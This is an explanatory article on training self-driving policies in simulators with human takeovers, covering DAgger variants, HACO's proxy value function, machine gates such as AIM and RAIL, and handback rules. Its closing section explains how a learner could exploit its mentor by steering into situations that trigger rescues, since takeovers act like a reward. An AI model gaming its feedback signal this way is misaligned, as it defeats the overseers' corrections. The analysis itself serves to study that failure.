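# Human correction of a driving policy during simulated training

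## How a human corrects a driving policy while it learns in a simulator

Human correction of a driving policy is a method of training self-driving software in which a person watches the software learn to drive and steps in when it drives badly. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the car observes to steering, throttle and brake. Most of this training takes place in simulators, where a crash wastes only time. Researchers want the person's corrections to reduce crashes during training and to produce a policy that drives the way people think a car should, without anyone having to write that down as a formula.

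In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022), a person sits with their hands on a steering wheel while the learner, the agent whose policy is being trained, drives a simulated car towards a destination past traffic, cones and warning triangles. If the car drifts towards a cone, the person, here called the mentor, presses a paddle beside the wheel, steers round the cone with the wheel and pedals, and gives control back when the road is clear. This stretch of human driving is called a takeover. At each step of a takeover, meaning one round of observing and acting, the computer stores the situation on the road, the action the learner proposed and the action the mentor took instead. The learning algorithm uses these records to adjust the policy while training is still under way. One training run lasted about fifty minutes, or 30,000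 steps, and after that the car drives alone. Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024), in *HAIM-DRL*, liken this arrangement to a driving school.

Takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, though not steadily. *From Learning to Mastery* (2025) reports a run on a real car in which the human took over often during the first 10,000 steps, then less and less often until about step 40,000. Takeovers then rose sharply when pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles entered the scene, but by 80,000 steps the car completed its route without help.

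### States, actions, rewards and values

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by repeatedly acting and receiving a numerical reward. A state $s$ is the situation at one moment as the policy receives it. *MetaDrive* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the simulator used in the session above, defines the state as the car's speed, heading and steering, its distance from the road's edges, the positions of the next checkpoints on its route, and 240 distance readings that imitate a laser scanner with a range of 50 metres. An action $a$ is one setting of steering, throttle and brake. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives each possible action a probability in each state. If a stationary van is ahead, for example, the policy should assign most of the probability to braking or steering round it.

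The reward is a number that the simulator returns after each step, and somebody has to write the rule for it. MetaDrive's standard rule is

$$R = R_{disp} + 0.1\,R_{speed} + R_{term}.$$

The first term is the distance the car has moved along its lane since the previous step. The second is its speed as a fraction of 80 km/h. The third is zero until the episode (one trip) ends, when it becomes +10 if the car has reached its destination or −5 if it has crashed or left the road.

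Since an action can look harmless now and cause a crash later, the algorithm also needs an estimate of what follows. The Q-function, or value function, gives the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from there on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t)\right], \quad s_0=s,\ a_0=a.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, the crash penalty of −5 counts as about −1.8 when the crash is 100 steps away.

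A replay buffer stores past steps, from which the algorithm draws batches for training, so one near miss with a lorry can contribute to many updates. Actor-critic learning uses two networks. The critic estimates $Q$, and training moves its estimate for one step towards the reward received plus its discounted estimate for the next step. The actor is the policy, and training makes it more likely to choose actions to which the critic assigns high values. Once the critic assigns a low value to accelerating towards a stationary car, the actor does so less often.

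### Why trial and error is not enough

A learner that starts with random actions has to crash many times to learn that crashing is bad. In *CARLA*, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained a policy by reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, or about twelve days of non-stop driving, which they described as limited training data by the standards of the field. No mentor could watch all of that driving. Crashes in a simulator hurt nobody, so their number matters mostly as a forecast of how often the same method would crash a real car.

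The reward is the other difficulty. Li and colleagues, in the copilot study, argue that nobody can write a reward function that produces all of overtaking, yielding, emergency stopping and negotiation with other drivers, so their method, HACO, learns without any reward from the simulator. The MetaDrive formula, for example, has no term for yielding. If displacement is in metres, its crash penalty equals the reward for five metres of progress, though most of the deterrent comes from the crash ending the episode and with it all further reward. Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024), in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, cite a 2023 analysis by Knox and colleagues in which many of the reward functions in the driving literature failed basic consistency checks.

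### Why copying recorded driving is not enough

An alternative is to record a good driver and train the policy to copy what the driver did. The simplest form of this is behavioural cloning, which treats driving as a prediction problem. It takes demonstrations, which are recorded pairs of state and human action, and adjusts the policy until its action in each recorded state is as close as possible to the human's. The policy can learn this way without crashing, and no one has to write a reward function.

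What goes wrong is distribution shift, the mismatch between the states in the training data and those that the policy reaches when it drives itself. A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so the recordings contain hardly any examples of a car with two wheels over the line. The policy makes a small steering error, arrives in just such a state, has no example to go by, and makes a larger error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result of Ross and Bagnell that puts a number on this. If a policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the states that the expert visits, its expected cost $J$ over a trip of $T$ steps satisfies

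$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^{*}) + T^{2}\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the expert. Take a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, so $T = 600$, and an error rate of one in a thousand. If errors did not breed further errors, one would expect 0.6 of them in that minute. The bound allows 360. This is a worst case, but some problems do reach quadratic growth, so no cleverer proof will remove it.

The same paper includes a driving example from the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human supplied the correct steering. Adding more laps of human driving to the training data did not reduce the number of falls, because most of the laps looked alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

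### DAgger, HG-DAgger and intervention-weighted regression

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), collects the human's answers in the states that the learner itself reaches. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Record the expert driving and train a first policy on the recording.
2. Let that policy drive, and store the states that it visits.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of those states.
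4. Add the answers to all earlier data, train a new policy on the whole set, and return to step 2.

In the original version, the expert may also do some of the driving in step 2. At each moment, the car receives the expert's action with probability $\beta$ and the learner's action otherwise, and $\beta$ shrinks from round to round. On the floating track, with one lap of new data per round, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

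DAgger replaces the quadratic bound with $J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^{*}) + uT\epsilon_{N}$ plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy over all the states collected, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip if the expert drives from then on. For a car that has drifted slightly out of its lane, $u$ is small because a good driver corrects the error within a few steps. When a wrong action leads to something no driver could undo, $u$ can be as large as the length of the trip, $T$, and the guarantee is no better than the quadratic bound. The theory therefore favours DAgger only when mistakes are recoverable, as they often but not always are in driving.

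Textbooks still teach the method in this form. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as behavioural cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data. Step 3 is awkward for a human at a steering wheel, though. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that with $\beta = 0$ the human's steering has no effect, so they get no feedback from the car, while with a larger $\beta$ control switches back and forth between the human and the policy, and the car seems to respond late. People adapt to this lag by steering differently, often overcorrecting, and the algorithm then records the distorted steering as the correct action.

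Their human-gated version lets the person decide. A gate is the rule or person that determines who has control; in HG-DAgger it is a function $g(s)$ that equals 1 when the human judges the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise, so that the car follows

$$\pi_{i}(s) = g(s)\,\pi_{H}(s) + (1 - g(s))\,\pi_{N}(s),$$

with $\pi_H$ the human and $\pi_N$ the learner (the original also allows for the human seeing more of the situation than the learner does). The human keeps control without interruption until the car is safe again. Only these recovery stretches enter the training data. Kelly and colleagues tried this on a two-lane road full of stationary cars, both in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles, where the driver took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. They first trained a policy on 10,000 recorded human actions and then added up to 2,000 more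 in each of five rounds. They also state a condition: the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it.

HG-DAgger discards everything that the learner did by itself. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, saw a cost in that. A policy that trains only on human recoveries can change a great deal from one round to the next, and then it makes new mistakes in new places. Their intervention-weighted regression (IWR) keeps two sets of data, the human's steps $(s_I, a_I)$ and the learner's own steps $(s_R, a_R)$, and draws from both in equal proportion while it minimises

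$$\lVert \pi_\theta(s_I) - a_I \rVert^2 + \lVert \pi_\theta(s_R) - a_R \rVert^2.$$

If the human drove for a tenth of the time, each human step counts nine times as much as each learner step. The second term keeps the policy close to its earlier behaviour.

IWR was made for robot arms, and its rationale comes from their tasks. A simulated arm that has to put a pod into a coffee machine tends to fail at the few points that require precision, so a human takeover marks one of those points. Mandlekar and colleagues contrast this with staying on a road, where many different actions will work. Driving experiments are needed to show whether the weighting helps a car as much as an arm.

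The imbalance that IWR addresses occurs in driving. *Learning from Human Driving* (2026) had drivers correct a policy by keyboard in eight simulated towns. The software flagged each corrected frame and stored the human's action with it. In one example, the policy steered at −0.16 and the human at −0.34. The policy could already handle straight roads, so people had to intervene only at intersections and in turns, and corrected frames were scarce. To compensate, the team flipped and rotated the camera images until it had 200,000 frames.

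### What a takeover, a demonstration and a rating each tell the learner

A demonstration pairs a state with an action that a person thought was right. Its weakness is that it covers only the states a good driver gets into. The data does not include the learner's own actions, so a demonstration cannot label any of them as wrong.

During a takeover, the car is in a state that the learner reached by its own driving, or in one that follows shortly after. Each of these states has two actions, the one the learner proposed and the one the human took instead. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, draw three inferences from such data: the human's action is good, the action the human interrupted is bad, and any action the human let pass is acceptable. HG-DAgger uses only the first. IWR adds something like the third, since it copies the learner's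 uninterrupted steps, including those that led up to the takeover, but it does not push the policy away from the interrupted action. The third inference is also the least reliable, because if the human looks away for two seconds, everything the car did in that time is treated as approved.

A person rates the driving after it happens, by scoring a clip or picking the better of two. Each rating covers a whole sequence of states and actions, so the algorithm has to work out from many ratings which actions made the difference. Even then, a low score doesn't show what the car should have done instead, and nobody protects the car while it drives. However, a rater doesn't need a steering wheel or quick reflexes, and can see how a manoeuvre turned out before judging it.

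### The simulators and the usual test

Most of the experiments run in MetaDrive or CARLA. MetaDrive generates its roads from blocks. Each block is a straight, a curve, a ramp, a fork, a roundabout or one of two kinds of intersection. MetaDrive picks a block, turns it to fit an open end of the existing road, and keeps it if it doesn't cross the road already built. Otherwise it tries another. Experimenters can generate as many different maps as they want this way. MetaDrive's graphics are plain, so it can run at up to 300 frames a second on an ordinary PC.

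CARLA, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues built on the game engine Unreal Engine 4, provides far more visual detail, including buildings, pedestrians, camera images and, in the first release, 18 combinations of light and weather. Artists modelled its towns by hand, so it has few of them. The first release had two, Town 1 with 2.9 km of road for training and Town 2 with 1.4 km for testing. Both simulators are still used, for example in the experiments in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

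Researchers usually test a policy on roads it did not train on. In the copilot study, the mentor supervised the learner on 50 generated scenes, and the policy then drove 50 other scenes with nobody to take over. In CARLA, the same team trained in Town 1 and tested in Town 2. Some later experiments keep the 50 training and 50 test scenes but replace the live mentor with a simulated human, a trained network that takes over by a fixed rule. The simulated human that Peng and colleagues used in MetaDrive reached its destination in only about 80 per cent of episodes when it drove by itself.

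Success rate is the share of test episodes in which the car reaches its destination. CARLA's original test set a time limit but let the car ignore speed limits and traffic lights. A safety violation is a collision or similar critical failure. Researchers count violations either over all of training, to see how safe the learning process was, or per test episode, to see how safe the finished policy is. In MetaDrive's safety tasks, a collision adds 1 to the count and the car drives on. A policy can therefore knock over cones and still succeed, so success rate and violations need to be read together. Collisions are counted at each time step, so one long scrape may count several times. Peng and colleagues instead report a crash rate, the share of episodes that end in a collision, so their figures are not directly comparable with violation counts.

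The term "unseen roads" is also misleading, because in MetaDrive these roads usually come from the same generator as the training roads. Li and colleagues showed in the 2021 MetaDrive paper that policies trained on a single map did much worse on new ones, and that training on more maps overcame this problem. But more generated maps did not raise success on 100 scenes imported from Waymo's recordings of real traffic, while adding real scenes to the training set did.

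## When control passes to the human and when it returns

However many people and networks take part in a training session, the simulated car carries out one action per step, and the gate settles whose. Kelly and colleagues wrote their gate as a function of the state alone, $g(s)$. In the copilot study, Li and colleagues made it depend on the learner's proposal as well. Their indicator $I(s,a_n)$ equals 1 if the mentor rejects the learner's action $a_n$ in state $s$, and 0 if the mentor lets it pass. The car then executes

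$$\hat a = I(s,a_n)\,a_h + \bigl(1-I(s,a_n)\bigr)\,a_n,$$

where $a_h$ is the mentor's action. A car closing on a stationary van shows why the proposal matters. If the learner is already braking hard, the mentor has nothing to correct. If it is accelerating, the mentor has to act at once, although the state is the same in both cases.

### The mixed behaviour policy

Under such a gate, the car follows neither the learner's policy $\pi_n$ nor the mentor's policy $\pi_h$. It follows the mixed behaviour policy $\pi_b$, which one can derive by counting the ways in which the car might come to execute some action $a$. The learner may propose $a$ and the mentor let it pass, with probability $\pi_n(a\mid s)(1-I(s,a))$. Or the learner may propose something that the mentor rejects, after which the mentor chooses $a$. The probability of a rejection, added up over everything the learner might propose,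 is

$$G(s)=\int I(s,a')\,\pi_n(a'\mid s)\,da',$$

and the sum of the two routes is

$$\pi_b(a\mid s)=\pi_n(a\mid s)\bigl(1-I(s,a)\bigr)+\pi_h(a\mid s)\,G(s).$$

Suppose there is a cone ahead, and the learner chooses to go straight on with probability 0.7, brake with probability 0.2 and steer left with probability 0.1. The mentor rejects only going straight on, so it takes over with probability $G=0.7$. When in control, it steers left with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2. The car therefore brakes with probability $0.2+0.7\times0.2=0.34$ and steers left with probability $0.1+0.7\times0.8=0.66$. It never goes straight on, although the learner alone would do so with probability 0.7.

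The formula assumes that the mentor can veto each proposed action before the car takes it. A real mentor reacts a moment after seeing what the car is doing, then keeps control for several seconds, regardless of what the learner would have done at each step.

Even with an ideal mentor, the situations recorded in the replay buffer differ from those the learner would meet alone, and the difference grows along the trip. Li and colleagues' session ran at about ten steps a second, so a learner that makes a serious mistake once in a hundred steps on average has a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent, chance of driving for ten seconds without one. With a mentor, it nearly always gets through those ten seconds, so the buffer fills with later stretches of road that the learner would rarely reach alone. The buffer holds very little about what happens after an uncorrected mistake, such as how the car handles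 with two wheels on the verge.

Li and colleagues consider the first effect an advantage because the mentor's demonstrations start from states the learner has just reached, which reduces distribution shift. The second effect is a hazard because a value function fitted to these records estimates how well the learner and mentor drive together, so an action that regularly leads to a rescue can look harmless. HACO therefore also penalizes the learner for causing takeovers.

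### Paddles and steering wheels

Pressing the paddle in HACO is a deliberate act, so it marks exactly when the takeover began. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop AI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes Hug-DRL (human-guidance-based deep reinforcement learning), a method that combines takeovers with a reward from the simulator. Hug-DRL has no separate takeover control and instead detects a takeover from the movement of the steering wheel. When the mentor turns the wheel by more than five degrees, the computer gives the mentor full authority. After detecting no change in the wheel's angle for 0.2 seconds, it returns full authority to the learner.

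Taking over by turning the wheel suits a person's reflexes, since somebody who sees the car heading for a barrier will turn the wheel anyway. It also lets people with no practice take part, and some of the 40 participants had neither a driving licence nor any prior session on the simulator. But a takeover ends when the wheel is still, on the assumption that the driver is then willing to give up control. Read literally, this rule removes control from a driver who holds the wheel at a constant angle through a long bend. The wheel is still turned by more than five degrees at that point, so the computer would presumably hand control straight back. The return button in Kelly and colleagues' car avoids this ambiguity.

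Both interfaces give the person either full control or none. Averaging the person's and the policy's actions would be a poor alternative, because if one steered left around a cone and the other steered right, the average would steer the car into the cone.

### A gate based on probability

If a computer is to operate the gate, it needs a rule. One such rule compares the learner's action with what the human would probably do, and passes control when the human policy gives that action a probability below a threshold $\eta$:

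$$I(s,a_n)=1 \quad\text{if}\quad \pi_h(a_n\mid s)<\eta.$$

For steering, which varies continuously, $\pi_h$ is a probability density, so the rule allows for how much human drivers vary. Suppose steering runs from −1 to 1, the human steers around −0.2 on average, and the learner proposes 0. In a narrow gap between parked cars, where the human's steering has a standard deviation of 0.1, the density at the learner's action is 0.54. On a wide, empty road, where the standard deviation is 0.4, it is 0.88. A threshold of 0.7 would trigger a takeover in the gap but not on the open road, even though the learner deviates by the same amount in both places. However, once the standard deviation exceeds about 0.57, even the human's own average action has a density below 0.7, and the gate would reject every action.

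$\pi_h$ is hard to obtain because a person supplies one action at a time and no probabilities for the actions not taken. The computer therefore needs a model of the person, fitted to recorded driving. That model also suffers from distribution shift, and is least reliable in the unusual states where a takeover matters most. If it were good enough to judge every action, it could drive the car itself. The rule is therefore best suited to experiments where a trained network stands in for the human, since its probabilities can be read directly. Li and colleagues had used a trained policy as the monitor in an earlier method, Expert-Guided Policy Optimization. For HACO, they replaced it with a person and dropped the explicit takeover function.

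### Who should decide

A person can foresee that the lorry two cars ahead is about to brake, and can give a learner more freedom as it improves, without anyone having to program either behaviour. But the person must watch all the time. In HACO's main experiment, the mentor drove for an average of 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or roughly 14 of the 50 minutes, and had to be ready to take over during the other 36. Li and colleagues had participants rest for at least three hours after each session.

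A machine gate lets the person do something else until the software alerts them. This works only if the alert comes at the right time, because nobody is watching to notice a missed one.

Most of the earlier machine gates measure uncertainty. Ensemble-DAgger trains several policies on the same data and calls the expert when the variance of their proposed actions exceeds a threshold. This assumes that the policies will disagree in states that are new to them, and that mistakes happen in those states. ThriftyDAgger also uses disagreement among several policies to measure novelty, and adds an estimate of risk. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that novelty is not the same as error. In one of their examples from MetaDrive, the car ahead turned right without warning and the learner needed help, but the uncertainty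 measure stayed low. In another, the measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the learner could already manage.

Their alternative, the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), learns to predict when the expert would step in. It works as follows.

1. The expert watches the first two trips and takes over when necessary. The computer stores the expert's steps in one buffer and the learner's own steps in another.
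2. A network $Q^I(s,a)$ learns to score the need for a takeover. In every state in the expert's buffer, training moves the score of the expert's action $a_h$ towards −1. It moves the score of the learner's current action $a_n$ towards +1 if the two actions differ by more than a tolerance, that is, if $\lVert a_n-a_h\rVert^2>\epsilon$.
3. A second training term moves the score of each step towards 0.99 times the highest score available at the next step. High scores thereby spread back to the moments before a mistake, including moments at which the expert has never intervened.
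4. From then on, the learner drives unwatched. The software calls the expert when the score of the learner's action exceeds a threshold $\beta$, which it sets at the 95th percentile of the scores in the learner's own buffer.
5. The expert drives until the two actions differ by no more than $\epsilon$. The policy trains on the expert's steps by imitation, the software updates $Q^I$ and $\beta$, and the learner carries on.

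With $f=1$ when the actions differ by more than the tolerance and $f=0$ otherwise, the loss in step 2 is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\bigl(Q^I(s,a_h)+1\bigr)^2\right]+\mathbb{E}\left[f(a_n,a_h)\bigl(Q^I(s,a_n)-1\bigr)^2\right].$$

Unlike in the usual value function, a high value here indicates trouble. As the learner comes to act like the expert in a given state, $f$ becomes 0 there, so the score falls.

Cai and colleagues gave each method 2,000 steps of an expert's time in MetaDrive. They counted every step the expert watched for the human-gated methods, but only the steps the expert drove for the machine-gated ones. To compare the gates fairly, they trained the driving policy in all five methods to imitate the expert's steps. One of the five, the human-gated Proxy Value Propagation, uses a learned value function to keep takeovers rare.

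| Method | Who opens the gate | Steps the expert drove | All training steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | expert | 900 | 2,000 | 0.61 |
| Proxy Value Propagation | expert | 400 | 2,000 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble-DAgger | software | 2,000 | 3,600 | 0.60 |
| ThriftyDAgger | software | 2,000 | 9,500 | 0.58 |
| AIM | software | 1,900 | 7,700 | 0.82 |

AIM came close to the expert's success rate of 0.84, and Cai and colleagues report a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in takeover cost and learning efficiency. Without the training term in step 3, AIM's success rate fell to 0.57, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from requesting help before a mistake.

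On a simple test road with cones and one roadblock, AIM called the expert only near the obstacles after 2,000 steps, and not at all after 4,000. ThriftyDAgger called the expert almost continuously along the straight during the first 2,000 steps, and was still calling near the cones and the roadblock at 4,000.

The comparison with the human-gated methods depends on how human effort is counted. Of the methods in the table, Proxy Value Propagation had the expert drive the fewest steps. Cai and colleagues' count is fair if the mentor can leave the screen between calls. That is plausible in a simulator, because the simulation can be paused until the mentor is back at the wheel.

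It is harder to say whether AIM would do as well with people, because a trained network played the expert throughout. Cai and colleagues explain that experiments with people take a long time and vary from trial to trial, and they list the lack of a user study as a limitation. The network had trained for 20 million steps, always had an action ready, and could take over within a single step. In the first two trips it also took over by the same distance rule that AIM uses to label its training data, so the rule AIM had to learn matched its own assumptions. A person who takes over late, or lets a clumsy but safe manoeuvre pass, would be harder to predict. The saving in mental effort is inferred from step counts, since a network doesn't get tired.

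Lower scores alone can't explain the reduction in calls in step 4. Because $\beta$ is a percentile, about one in twenty states in the learner's buffer have scores above it, however good the policy becomes. The reduction must come from shorter takeovers, or from the learner now meeting easier states than those in its buffer.

### RAIL and the programmed shield

The software can also call on programmed corrections instead of a person. RAIL, the system in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, first uses a small set of these, called shields. One acts on the steering, another brakes and a third caps the speed. The human can override the car at any time, but the gate operates without waiting for an override.

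RAIL combines three warning signs, each scaled from 0 to 1, into one risk score. The first is a mismatch between the curve the car planned and the curve it drove. The second is a short time to collision, and the third is a laser scan that looks unlike normal scans. If $r_i$ is the strength of a sign and $w_i$ its weight, the score is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_i r_i).$$

The weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the gate opens when the score exceeds 0.3. According to the paper, this form lets a single strong warning raise the alarm. With these settings, only time to collision can do that, because it can reach 0.4 by itself, while each of the other two reaches at most 0.3. Moderate warnings can also open the gate together. For example, a collision warning of 0.6 and a steering mismatch of 0.4 give a score of 0.33.

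Above the threshold, RAIL executes $(1-\alpha)a_n+\alpha\tilde a$, where $a_n$ is the learner's action, $\tilde a$ is the shield's modified version of it, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, grows with the risk. If the learner's throttle is 0.6, the shield's is −0.4, and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the car gets 0.1. Blending these actions is safer than blending those of two independent drivers, because the shield modifies the learner's own plan.

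RAIL also learns which shield to use. It counts a choice as a success if no takeover follows within a set time, and deducts a small penalty for changing the learner's action. Without that penalty, the system used its shields too much. The average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h, and the success rate fell from 0.85 to 0.74. Removing the time-to-collision sign lowered the success rate more, to 0.67.

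Shields should reduce the mentor's work, and the paper tests this by interfering with the car's sensors and controls. When false laser readings simulated an obstacle four metres ahead, a takeover occurred in 3 per cent of episodes with RAIL and 24 per cent with HACO. When an attacker altered the steering or throttle commands, takeovers occurred in 37 per cent of episodes with RAIL and 90 per cent with HACO. The paper does not state whether a person or a trained network supplied these takeovers, so they are weak evidence about how often a live mentor would step in.

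### Short and long takeovers, continuous and intermittent guidance

Even when the human alone decides when to take over, mentors can intervene in different ways. Li and colleagues asked participants to try two styles with HACO, intervening either rarely and for a long stretch each time, or often and briefly. The policy trained with rare, long takeovers reached its destination in 39.7 per cent of test episodes, against 83 per cent for standard HACO with frequent takeovers. The first figure comes from a single run and the second is the average of three, with one participant per experiment. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the three standard runs had a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points, but the lower figure could still reflect one person's teaching.

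One possible explanation is that HACO assigns the learner a takeover cost only at the first step of each takeover. If a mentor drives for 1,000 steps, the learner receives 50 of these signals about what it did wrong when the steps are spread over 50 takeovers, but only ten when they are spread over ten.

*Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the Hug-DRL study, compared two schedules of human guidance. Ten licensed drivers each trained a learner over 500 episodes of overtaking on a two-lane road. Under continuous guidance, the drivers watched every episode. Under intermittent guidance, they could intervene in only 30 of every 100 episodes, and the experimenters switched off the monitors for the rest. Participants drove 25 per cent of all steps under continuous guidance and 14.9 per cent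 under intermittent guidance.

The reward rose earlier with continuous guidance, but in the example runs it ended at about the same level under both schedules. In the episodes without human help, the average reward was −0.26 with continuous guidance and −0.42 with intermittent guidance, a difference that was not statistically significant ($p=0.064$). Participants rated their workload on a scale from 1 to 5 and found intermittent guidance less demanding.

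The difference in reward was not significant, but the study had ten participants, and a larger group might well have shown a small advantage for continuous guidance. The order of the sessions could also have contributed to such an advantage, because participants had another half-hour of practice before the continuous session. Wu and colleagues measured these rewards during training, not in a separate driving test.

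The two studies can both be right because they varied different things. Li and colleagues changed the length of each takeover while the mentor watched throughout, whereas Wu and colleagues changed how many episodes the mentor watched. Participants could still intervene as often and as briefly as they liked within those episodes, and a gate that closes after 0.2 seconds of stillness encourages short takeovers.

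The learners also received different feedback. In Hug-DRL, the learner still receives the simulator's reward when the monitors are off, so a crash in an unwatched episode is still penalized. HACO has no such reward, so if its mentor were absent for 70 of every 100 episodes, all the driving in those episodes would count as approved. Intermittent guidance is therefore a reasonable way to reduce the mentor's workload when there is a reward function, but it is risky when the learner's only feedback comes from the mentor.

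### Giving control back

After steering round a cone, a mentor may keep driving for another ten seconds because the road is clear and there is no hurry to hand back control. At ten steps a second, two seconds of avoidance produce 20 recorded steps and the ordinary driving adds 100, so only one in six of the mentor's steps shows how to avoid the cone.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) reports an effect of this kind with real robot arms. In seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box, Tang and Zhi trained a policy on 30 demonstrations and improved it in two rounds of takeovers by a live operator. They compared manual switching, in which the operator decided when to take and return control, with automatic switching, in which software decided. After two rounds, the policies trained with automatic switching succeeded in 80.0 per cent of attempts on average, against 68.6 per cent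 with manual switching, and the operator had driven the arms for 122.9 seconds per task instead of 179.9. Manual switching still did slightly better in two of the seven tasks.

Tang and Zhi attribute the gain to how the takeovers ended. Operators who decided for themselves when to return control tended to keep driving after they had recovered, into states that the policy could already handle, and these extra steps diluted the correction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment changed both when takeovers started and when they ended, so part of the gain may come from starting them at better moments.

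While the operator is in control, AutoIntervene keeps the policy running in the background to decide when to return control to it. It compares the camera images and the policy's proposed movements with the recordings the policy was trained on. The policy must meet a stricter standard to regain control than to keep it. A policy in control passes if its image match is above the 5th percentile of successful demonstrations and its movement deviation is below the 95th. To regain control, its match must be above the 30th percentile and its deviation below the 70th, twice in a row. The gap between the two standards prevents control from switching back and forth.

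Tang and Zhi tested whether this was necessary by moving a box five centimetres during a task. An adapted version of RND-DAgger, an earlier method with one threshold for both directions, often returned control and then took it away again. An adapted version of LazyDAgger, which waits until the operator's and policy's actions agree, never returned control correctly in ten trials because those actions kept differing during the recovery. AIM ends its takeovers with a similar test of agreement. It could have the same problem with a live mentor, since a person may pass a parked van more widely than the learner would, even when the learner's line is safe.

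Returning control to the policy too early is also riskier with a car than with a robot arm. An arm can usually hold still over a half-folded towel while the policy recovers. A car travelling at 60 km/h, still angled towards a barrier when the policy regains control, covers almost 17 metres in the next second.

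## Learning from takeovers without a reward function

At each step of a takeover, the mentor's action $a_h$ replaces the learner's proposal $a_n$, presumably because the mentor thinks it better. Each replacement therefore ranks $a_h$ above $a_n$ in state $s$, and HACO trains its policy on these rankings instead of a reward.

An ordering contains less information than a reward. It doesn't specify how much better the mentor's action was, or whether a third action would have been better still. It also compares actions only within one state, so it can't show by itself that approaching a cone at 30 km/h was better than approaching it at 60 km/h.

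### The proxy value function in HACO

HACO is an actor-critic method, so it needs a critic that assigns values to actions. Li and colleagues call theirs a proxy value function because it takes the place of the value function that a reward would have produced. Two terms make up its loss, the quantity that training minimises. The first is the gap term,

$$I(s,a_n)\,\bigl(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\bigr),$$

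where $I$ is the gate's indicator, equal to 1 during a takeover. Suppose the critic values driving on towards the cone at 0.5 and steering left at 0.2. The term equals 0.3, and training reduces it by lowering the first value and raising the second. It doesn't stop when the order is right, because a larger gap always makes the term smaller. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, a method for learning from fixed recordings that keeps the values of unfamiliar actions low.

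Because the critic is a network and not a table, a correction at one cone also changes the values at similar cones. But the mentor gives no ordering for the seconds before a takeover, when the car was already on course for the cone. The second term carries values back to those states. For every step in the buffer, it moves the value of the executed action $\hat a_t$ towards the target

$$y=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi_n(\cdot\mid s_{t+1})}\bigl[Q(s_{t+1},a')-\alpha\log\pi_n(a'\mid s_{t+1})\bigr].$$

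This is the usual actor-critic target with the reward left out. The value of an action now depends on how good the learner's options are one step later, which depends on the step after that, and so on. Together, the two terms give the critic's full loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\bigl(y-Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\bigr)^2+I(s_t,a_{n,t})\bigl(Q(s_t,a_{n,t})-Q(s_t,a_{h,t})\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Without the logarithm in the target, a critic that always output zero would have zero loss if the mentor never took over. All the information about good driving in the proxy values therefore comes from takeovers.

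The logarithm is the entropy term. Entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices. Because $-\log\pi_n(a'\mid s)$ is large for actions the policy seldom chooses, the term gives the learner a bonus, scaled by $\alpha$, for spreading its choices over several actions. Li and colleagues included it because a learner that always does the same thing rarely reaches states with high proxy values, which leaves little value to pass back to earlier states.

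To see what the critic had learned, Li and colleagues placed the car by hand at different points on a map and plotted the value of the action the policy chose at each one. The values were low around traffic cones and near a vehicle merging into the lane. In a scene where the car could pass another vehicle on either side, the values were much higher on the right, and the policy did pass on the right. Li and colleagues compare this with a human preference for passing on that side. MetaDrive's reward has no term for which side a car passes on, so training on the reward would not directly favor either side. The paper shows only four scenes plotted this way, and they illustrate the learned values but don't test them.

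### How the learner can exploit its mentor

A policy that simply maximised these values would learn to get into trouble, because they reflect how well the learner and mentor drive together.

A short calculation shows where the temptation comes from. When the mentor drives, the executed action is $a_h$, and the parts of the loss that depend on its value are $(y-Q(s,a_h))^2-Q(s,a_h)$. Their sum is smallest at

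$$Q(s,a_h)=y+\tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The gap term thus has the same effect on the mentor's action as a reward of 0.5 for every step of human driving. This is only roughly true of a network, because the calculation treats each value as separately adjustable. If the learner takes an equally good action without help, $I$ is 0 and the gap term disappears, so that action gets no such reward. High values then build up in situations where the mentor often has to drive, such as at the edge of the road, and the second term of the loss passes them back to the actions that lead there.

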